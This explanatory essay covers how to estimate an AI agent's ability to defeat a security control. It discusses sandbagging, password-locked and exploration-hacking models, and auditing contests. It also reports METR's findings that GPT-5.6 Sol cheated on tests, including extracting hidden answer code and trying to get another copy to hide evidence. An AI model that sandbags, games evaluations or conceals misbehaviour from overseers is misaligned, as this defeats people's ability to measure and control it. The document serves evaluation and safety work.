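A helpful-only version is a good check for refusals but a poor one for sandbagging. Clymer argues that training a model to help with everything removes habits that show up across many tasks. It probably removes harm aversion, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks. But a sandbagging model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most, and the training may never include those.

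If a model holds back on a few tasks, its scores on them may dip visibly. Testers can look for a dip by comparing the model's scores with those of its predecessors and with its own scores on easier tasks. For example, the payroll firm could grade its dummy archives by difficulty and give each model 20 attempts at each grade.

| Difficulty | Opened by the previous model | Opened by the new model |
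|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 (closest to the real lock) | 3 | 0 |

The new model does better than the old one on the first three grades but fails all 20 attempts at the fourth. If its success rate on grade 4 were still the old model's 15%, it would fail all 20 about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). Since it has improved on every other grade, bad luck is an even less likely explanation. The firm should look for a set-up failure that affects only grade 4, and if it finds none, it should suspect sandbagging.

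Clymer argues that this comparison exposes a model that sandbags on only a few tasks, because its scores on them dip. If the model sandbags on many tasks, its developer will probably train the habit out while trying to improve the model in general. But testers learn little from the comparison about an unfamiliar ability, because nobody knows what score to expect. The comparison can also fail to catch a model that imitates a real, weaker one, since it copies the weaker model's natural pattern of successes and failures.

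Testers can also read the transcripts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A firm can ask its vendor similar questions, such as whether training ever penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If so, the model may have learned to leave out what a reviewer would look for.

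Reading a model's reasoning works best for detecting held-back effort when holding back takes some thought. In 2025, METR gave models questions that they could answer only by using a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect that use from the reasoning. A model that has to work out in writing which mistakes will look natural should leave similar traces, but one that can do this without writing would leave none. Models have become much better at unwritten reasoning since METR's experiment.

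### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

Fine-tuning is a stronger check because it changes the model and doesn't depend on its cooperation. Testers divide a group of similar tasks into a training set and a test set, train the model to do well on the first, and then measure it on the second. By Clymer's argument, the result comes close to the model's real ability if three conditions hold:

1. *The model also holds back on the training tasks.* Otherwise the training has nothing to correct.
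2. *The training penalises underperformance.* The demonstrations or grades must be good enough for a held-back answer to score worse than a full effort.
3. *The training removes the behaviour it penalises.*

The third condition is plausible because holding back is a simple behavior. A sandbagging model reasons something like "this is a test, so I should do badly", and training can improve its results just by removing that step. Clymer expects this to take few examples, as training a model to stop refusing requests does.

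The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of them, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, where the model can keep failing it. Testers can reduce this risk by preparing several tasks of each important kind and putting some of each kind in both sets.

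If the training and test sets are too similar, training may teach the skill that testers wanted to measure. Taylor and colleagues saw this with noughts and crosses. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model that had seen one winning game could win every time by repeating the moves. But if the sets are very different, the model may sandbag only on the kind of task in the test set.

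Another weakness of demonstrations is that a model may be able to recognise text it didn't write. It could then do its best when continuing a human demonstration and hold back when continuing its own work. Clymer relays a suggestion from Fabien Roger of Redwood Research to splice human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind comes next.

The second condition fails if the graders are weak. A person who can't tell a brilliant answer from a good one will reward both equally, and a person who can't do the task well can't demonstrate it well. Giving people more time helps, since they can spend a week checking what an agent produced in five minutes, but it helps less when the agent uses methods that no person would think of.

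The third condition is most doubtful when testers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. This is the usual choice when nobody can write good demonstrations. The model could defeat it by never trying the methods that work, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and attempt *i* gets the training weight

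*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ,

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the average reward in the group, and σ is the spread of rewards. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the training has nothing to strengthen. For example, suppose that a model lets a correct answer through once in 10,000 attempts. A training run with eight attempts at each of 500 tasks has a 67% chance of never seeing a success.

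Clymer thinks people can often prevent exploration hacking by naming a promising method, telling the model to try it, and checking that it did. Without such a check, a training run that never improves the score is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

### Experiments on models that hide an ability

Researchers can test these methods by training a model to hide a skill and checking whether the methods uncover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to work at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

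Greenblatt and colleagues found that when a task called for a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject could also recover hidden performance on another, even when the two had different passwords. Demonstrations from a weak model did not recover full performance, however many the researchers used.

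Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden coding skill but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so gave few correct answers to reward. These were small models with artificial locks. Other small models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock.

*The Elicitation Game* also used a stronger lock called *circuit breaking*, which trains both the model's answers and its internal activity to differ when the password is missing, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden skill under both the ordinary lock and the stronger one, but *steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming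 tasks under the stronger lock, only fine-tuning worked.

That is a problem for a firm that rents its model and can't train it, because the payroll agent's work is much closer to programming than to multiple choice. If the vendor allows it, the firm can at least write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. The November 2026 study of attention heads found that this recovers part of a hidden skill without training.

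#### The auditing games

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues, at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, ran a contest in which the testers did not know. One team prepared five models, two of which held back unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, though two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were holding back, then another 80 when it could also train the models.

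| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Held back only on security tasks | Right | Wrong |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | Wrong | Wrong |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | Wrong | Right |
| Yew | Harmless and weak | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first phase, the testers suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and its mistakes looked natural. It also gained less from prompt changes than two harmless models did. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, pointed to Cedar, but the testers didn't trust them, partly because double negatives also triggered them.

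Fine-tuning recovered the hidden skills much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the right task restored both Cedar and Oak to full performance. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's security tasks, but Taylor and colleagues confirmed that result afterwards. Training on other tasks worked for Cedar, which held back on a broad range of tasks, but did almost nothing for Oak. Training against refusals helped neither model, though it had worked on password-locked models in earlier studies.

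The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly, because fine-tuning also improved some harmless models. For example, Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, which the testers took as a sign of sandbagging.

Someone judging a control can avoid much of this difficulty, because they don't need to know why a score rose to estimate capability. If fine-tuning on a few demonstrations raises the agent's score from 5% of the dummy archives to 25%, the firm should use 25% for a lock that has to hold against the agent itself. That figure may be too high. Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from its password, so the training did more than remove the sandbagging. However, an overestimate would only make the firm somewhat more cautious than necessary.

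The contest doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might resist training in ways that a password-locked one cannot. It might also be easier to catch, because it might have to reason in writing about when and how to fail.

#### Models that resist training

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resist reinforcement learning. They trained reasoning models to avoid high-scoring actions on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to recover the skill by rewarding success. The models' scores on those tasks stayed low, and they maintained their performance on unrelated tasks. Similar training had mostly recovered the hidden skills of the password-locked models of 2024, which only imitated a weaker model instead of following a deliberate strategy for failing.

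Monitors that read the written reasoning detected the locked models, as did monitors that saw only the actions. A test that added random noise to the weights also detected them. Fine-tuning on harmless example solutions quickly restored the hidden skill. Testers who can write even a few good demonstrations should therefore fine-tune on them before relying on reinforcement learning.

Jang and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in leading models that had not been locked. Given enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about avoiding exploration. They did so more often when they picked up that information from their environment than when the system prompt stated it. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models can already plan such a strategy, and that the main thing missing is the tendency to carry it out.

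### Evaluation awareness in current models

In the system cards of leading models, developers typically measure evaluation awareness by having another AI model search the written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). This misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. If a system card reports a rate of 2%, the model mentioned a test in 2% of transcripts, but it may have recognised one in many more.

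How often a model mentions tests also depends on its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who followed OLMo-3, an open model, through each stage of training. Mentions of tests were almost absent after initial training on text. They became much more common after fine-tuning on examples, fell during training on preferences between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Aranguri and Bloom had earlier found that extending only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled these mentions.

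It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks were correlated with safer behaviour across models, and that they caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. The effect may also occur without any remark, since Deckenbach and colleagues found that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work can score as safer without mentioning a test.

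Most of this evidence concerns tendencies and doesn't show that models hide skills when they notice a test. The extra refusals would still lower a capability score. A firm can check whether noticing a test affects the score by giving the agent the same dummy archives twice, once in an obvious test and once as part of ordinary work with realistic file names. If the agent opens more archives in the second version, the firm should use that score. If the scores match, the firm has learned less, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

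### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also score above its ability by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

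METR's usual measure is the time horizon, and for this model the figure depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

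Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The third figure puts it far ahead of both.

The figures differ so widely because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Rescoring a few runs can therefore change the estimate from hours to weeks, and excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

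METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

The trend was reasonable supporting evidence in June, but it can't reveal a sudden jump, because extrapolating from it means assuming there won't be one. The Zero Energy results later showed how sudden a jump can be. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

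### What the three scores assume

The same choice arises in any test with a simple success rate. If there are *N* runs, with *S* honest successes and *C* cheating runs, the three possible scores are

*S* / *N* ≤ *S* / (*N* − *C*) ≤ (*S* + *C*) / *N*.

Suppose the payroll firm's agent makes 40 attempts on the dummy archives, with 4 honest successes, 8 cheating runs and 28 failures. The score is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 12.5% if the firm excludes the cheating runs, and 30% if cheating counts as success.

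The lowest score assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have failed all eight runs, and the highest assumes that it would have succeeded in all eight. Dropping the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those archives as on the others. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard, the remaining archives are easier than average and the resulting 12.5% is too high. If it cheats whenever it notices a shortcut, even on tasks it could do, the figure may be too low.

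The firm should report all three scores, with the number of cheating runs beside them. Its threshold for the lock is 15%, so it could keep relying on the lock under two of the scores but not under the third. It should fix the flaw, state clearly which methods are off limits, and rerun the eight attempts, rather than choose a scoring rule after seeing the results. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may reduce cheating. If five of the eight reruns succeed, the score is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and the firm should stop relying on the lock. If it can't do the reruns, the safe choice is to use the 30% score.

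### Finding the cheating runs

All three scores depend on the testers having found the cheating, and a high score can include a lot of undetected cheating. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the developer jumploops (2026) describes building a scaffold in which one agent supervises others. The developer reports reaching 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and only then discovering that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat.

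Automatic checks can narrow the search, for example by flagging runs that finish far too quickly, score higher than an honest solution could, or open files that belong to the scoring program. An AI reviewer can also search the written reasoning. METR found many cases of cheating by GPT-5 this way. In its earlier work, the models' reasoning often showed that they knew users wouldn't want the behaviour, which may explain why the method works.

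A person should then read every flagged run, because some will be innocent. For example, an agent may open a scoring file to find out what format its answer needs. Reviewers should write down which rule the agent broke and whether it would have completed the task without breaking it.

Reviewers also need to read some successes that raised no flag. Suppose a test has 100 successes, of which 18 are flagged, and a reviewer confirms 15 of those as cheating. The reviewer then reads 30 of the other 82, chosen at random. If one of the 30 is cheating, the best estimate is that about three of the 82 are. If none is, there could still be as many as six among the 82, at the 95% confidence level. The published score should also reflect that uncertainty.

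### What a cheating run shows about a control

A run in which the agent cheated can't be used as evidence of the skill under test. If the agent fooled the scoring program, for example, we still don't know whether it can open an encrypted archive. But it did find and exploit a flaw in its environment, and a sandbox or monitor may be secure only if the system can't do that. METR's June progress report (2026) makes a similar connection, counting cheating in METR's own tests among incidents of agents overstepping their bounds, alongside cases where agents broke out of sandboxes or got around safeguards.

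How much a cheating run matters for a particular control depends on what the agent achieved.

| What happened in the run | As evidence of the tested skill | As evidence about the control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fooled the scoring program and the archive stayed shut | None | It can exploit flaws in the software around it |
| The agent found the password in a file that the testers had left behind | None | It can open the archive if the real server has a similar leak |
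| The agent opened the archive by a method that the instructions ruled out | None for the intended method | It can open the archive, unless something other than an instruction blocks that method |

The second and third rows count as successes against the lock. The firm claimed that the agent can't open the archive without being given the password, and an agent acting against its owner would have no reason to follow the rules of a test. If three of the eight cheating runs were of these kinds, the agent opened 7 of 40 archives, or 17.5%, which is above the threshold even without a rerun. The firm could lower that figure only by showing that the real server has no such leak and physically blocks the forbidden method.

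The number of runs in which an agent cheats depends on both its ability to find flaws and its inclination to cheat, so it doesn't measure the ability alone. To measure that ability, testers can set a proxy task in which they plant several harmless flaws in a closed test environment, tell the agent to look for them, and count how many it finds and can use.

A model that appears to cheat less than its predecessor may be better behaved or better at hiding what it does. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, partly because OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A firm that sees fewer flagged runs after an update should therefore repeat the test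 with planted flaws before it lowers its estimate.

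## Turning test results into an estimate with a margin of error

After the payroll firm reruns the eight cheating attempts, its final count is 9 archives opened in 40 attempts, or 22.5%. With only 40 attempts, luck could have changed that figure substantially. The 95% *confidence interval*, a range built so that it misses the true rate in about one test in twenty, runs from roughly 12% to 38%. The firm should use the top of that range to judge the lock.

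The interval accounts only for luck. The real lock may be harder than the dummies, and the agent will get many more attempts than the testers gave it, so the firm needs a way to extend its result to harder tasks and more attempts.

### The time-horizon formula

The best-known link between difficulty and success is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the *geometric mean* of their successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *p* is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

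ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which statisticians call the *logit* of *p*. A higher *a* means better chances on a task of any given length. The slope *b* is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task gets twice as long. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = 2^((*a* − logit *p*) / *b*).

At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is *T* = 2^(*a*/*b*). The horizon at any other success rate is then

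*t*ₚ = *T* × 2^(−logit(*p*) / *b*).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, so each doubling in task length cuts its odds of success by about 45%.

| Success rate | Logit | Task length, in human expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.2 hours |
| 50% | 0 | 16 hours |
| 10% | −2.20 | 200 hours |
| 1% | −4.60 | 3,200 hours |

On this curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would still succeed about 14% of the time at a task eight times that long, so the horizon is not an upper limit on the length of task the agent can complete.

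To use the curve, the firm has to estimate how long a person would need to open the archive without the password. METR mostly timed people who were new to the project, like a contractor on the first day. The firm's administrator knows the server and would finish sooner, so an outside expert's estimate fits the scale better.

### Why rare successes matter most

Someone buying an assistant cares about the 80% row of the table, because an assistant that fails half the time is a nuisance. The 1% row is much closer than the 50% row to what the firm needs, because the agent can defeat a lock by succeeding once. If the agent takes on 1,000 jobs and could open the archive in 1% of them, it would be able to do so about ten times. Even 1% is ten thousand times the one-in-a-million rate that the firm needed to keep its overall risk at 0.1%.

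Nobody has measured that end of the curve. The longest tasks in METR's collection at the start of 2026 take a person about 30 hours (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The 3,200-hour figure is more than a hundred times longer, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the same formula still applies there. Putting one in a million into the formula gives 137 million hours, or about 68,000 years of full-time work, which does not meaningfully describe any task.

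The result also depends heavily on the slope. Keep the 50% horizon at 16 hours and change *b*:

| Slope *b* | 80% horizon | 1% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 hours | 46,000 hours |
| 0.6 | 3.2 hours | 3,200 hours |
| 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 860 hours |

Two analysts could agree on the headline time horizon and still have estimates that differ by a factor of more than 50 at the end of the range that matters for the control measure.

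METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for a similar reason. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimates of very low success rates are just as easy to distort. If the true rate is 1%, a single cheating run that reviewers miss among 100 attempts doubles the estimate.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the real lock resembles the tasks that an agent always solves, the agent will open it on the first try, whatever the average success rate for locks of that difficulty.

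The curve is more useful for rejecting a control than for approving one. If the agent's horizon is 16 hours and an expert would need 20 hours to open the archive, the firm can reject the lock without further tests. If an expert would need 2,000 hours, the formula gives a success rate of about 1.5%, but the firm has no evidence that the true rate is close to that.

### How uncertain the published horizons are

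In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had so few tasks that long. With a slope of 0.6, the same interval at 1% success would run from about 1,700 to 11,000 hours, without allowing for uncertainty in the slope.

METR calculates these intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws a new collection of tasks at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. METR redraws whole families of related tasks as well as single tasks and runs, because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the collection, but it doesn't account for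 mistakes that affect every round in the same way.

METR found such a mistake in March 2026, in its *regularization*, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12, a small change next to the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, a METR employee, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She also reported that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. If a single success can defeat a control, 14 out of 19 is the more useful figure.

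The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task collection in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Most of these changes came from the new mix of tasks and from chance.

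#### The human times

Every horizon depends on how long people took, and METR often had to estimate this. It had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included:

- The confidence intervals widened by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that some experts never finish is harder than the successful times suggest.
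- If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A 16-hour horizon could then be 7 hours or 37.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version.

METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its levels, but whether a control measure holds depends on the level. ErnestScribbler could not test one weakness in the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

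#### The shape of the curve

METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this on METR's data for 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted it to the data. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

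They also fitted an *item-response* model, a method from educational testing that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. It allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Both new models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight-line version, mostly because they more closely fitted the results of AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, all three gave nearly the same curve.

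So the flat stretch makes little difference to a current system's 50% horizon. The finding matters more for tasks longer than any in the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue there, and the real curve could be unusually steep or flat. If it flattens after 30 hours, an agent's chance of completing a 3,200-hour task could be far above 1%.

### METR's November 2026 update

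By November, the old collection of tasks was too easy to measure the best models. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, which affects how soon a firm should test again.

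The models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and have no equally good way to reward a wise choice of research question.

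Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an earlier criticism of METR's work, reports that no model at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the original tasks. That would be a poor score for an assistant, but a control measure is useless if an agent can get past it 30% of the time.

How far a firm can rely on an agent's weak judgement depends on the route. An agent trying to open an archive can see whether each attempt worked and try again, so the firm should assume that the strong trend applies. An agent trying to talk an employee into sharing a password gets less clear feedback. Weak judgement might limit it there, but neither of METR's judgement tasks measured persuasion, so the firm would need to run its own test with its own staff before relying on that weakness at all.

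### Indices that combine many benchmarks

METR's horizons mostly cover software, machine learning and security tasks. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general index from Epoch AI mentioned earlier, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It also relies on item-response methods. In a simple version, the expected score of a model with ability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

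*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. An index can therefore still separate models after one benchmark has reached its ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian point out the drawback, which is that the resulting number has no meaning outside the index. "Sixteen hours of expert work" describes something, while "155 points" only places a model relative to others.

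#### The objection that no scale has equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark or index may represent a tiny gain in ability at one place on its scale and an enormous one at another. Lewis accepts that such measures can usually rank models, but doubts that we can use them to measure how much better one model is than another, or to determine whether progress is speeding up.

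The formula for the index shows why. Set *s* to 1 and define two new quantities, *c* = e^*C* and *d* = e^*D*. The formula becomes

*p* = *c* / (*c* + *d*).

Both versions predict the same scores, so no test result can favour one over the other. But models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale have abilities of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second, so the same progress looks steady on the first scale and exponential on the second.

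Claims about acceleration also depend on the index's scale. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a METR estimate based on AECI, a combined index for Anthropic's models. Suppose an index rises from 1 to 2 and then to 4 over two equal periods. Its pace has doubled, but its logarithm, which ranks the models identically, rises by the same amount in both periods. The 1.9-fold figure therefore describes capability only if each AECI point represents the same increase in capability. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses Epoch's index to check METR's trend. Agreement between the two is good evidence about which models are stronger, but much weaker evidence about how fast they are improving.

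The objection also applies to time horizons, even though they have real units, because an hour of human time is not a fixed amount of difficulty for an AI system. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons follow their estimates of general ability almost perfectly, and more closely than they follow the horizons from the item-response model. METR's chart may therefore work better as an ability index labeled in hours than as a measurement of hours.

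#### From an index to a particular job

Some analysts convert index scores into time horizons, which combines the uncertainties of both. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how models perform at real research work. For the same models, the converted horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models available in September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

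*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index.

These results are good evidence that AI is less useful at work than the charts suggest, but much weaker evidence that a control will hold. Real research work includes vague and sometimes impossible requests. An 80% horizon describes only what a system does reliably, so an agent that can be trusted alone with only 12 minutes of research might still open an archive once in a hundred attempts.

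A firm can safely use an index to rank models. If its vendor replaces the model with one that ranks higher, the firm should assume that the old test results underestimate the new one. It should not convert index points into a chance of opening the archive unless it has tested several models on its dummy archives and found a clear relationship. Even then, it has no basis for extending that relationship to a model stronger than any it tested.

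### When the test finds no successes

For a rare event, the most direct evidence is a large number of attempts at a close copy of the real control. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the test has not made implausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

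(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the *rule of three*, if the agent fails all 300 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 3/300, or 1%. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one success in *n* attempts, 6.3/*n* with two and 7.8/*n* with three.

The calculation also needs the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as with pass@*k* scores. With *p* at the 1% bound and 1,000 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. A lock that held in all 300 test attempts could therefore still be almost certain to fail during the approval period.

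The true rate may be well below the bound, but the test gives little reason to think it is low enough. Someone who began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely would, after 300 failures, put the probability of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at 1000/1301, or 77%. A common alternative starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low rates, lowers that to about 52%, which is still too high to justify relying on the lock.

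The number of clean trials needed grows quickly with the number of attempts and the strictness of the target. For 1,000 attempts:

| Acceptable chance of any success | Highest allowed rate per attempt | Trials needed with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 1,400 | About 4,300 |
| 5% | About 1 in 19,500 | About 58,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

Few firms can afford even the middle row if each attempt costs several dollars. They can instead test easier locks, where successes are common enough to count, and use the results as a safety margin. This again requires extrapolation, but over a much shorter distance than from a 30-hour task to a 3,200-hour one.

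### When the attempts are not independent

Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the agent-task pairs in METR's data had the same result in every run, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The firm therefore learns less from ten runs on one archive than from one run on each of ten archives.

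To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian use a *beta-binomial* model, in which each pair has its own success rate, drawn at random around an average. A correlation ρ says how alike the runs within a pair are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always agree. If φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance of success on the next run after *i* failures on the same archive is

*p*φ / (φ + *i*).

If the average success rate is 1% and the correlation is 0.5, φ equals 1. The chance of success is then 1% on the first run. If every earlier run failed, it falls to 0.5% on the second and 0.1% on the tenth, because each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't open this archive. As multiples of the first run's chance, the ten chances add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. Ten failed runs on one archive are therefore only about as much evidence that successes are rare as three independent failed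 runs.

Suppose the firm's 300 failures came from 10 runs on each of 30 dummy archives. The table shows the upper bound on the average success rate and the chance, at that rate, of at least one success in 1,000 attempts by the agent on the one real archive.

| Correlation between runs on one archive | Upper 95% bound after 0 of 300 | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
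| 0 | 1.0% | 99.996% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | About 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Correlation between runs makes the first figure worse but improves the second. If runs always agree, the test has effectively covered only 30 cases, so the bound is nearly ten times higher. But it also means that if the agent's first attempt on the real archive fails, all the others will too. The risk is then a 9.5% chance that the agent can open the archive on every attempt, which is still 95 times what the firm was prepared to accept.

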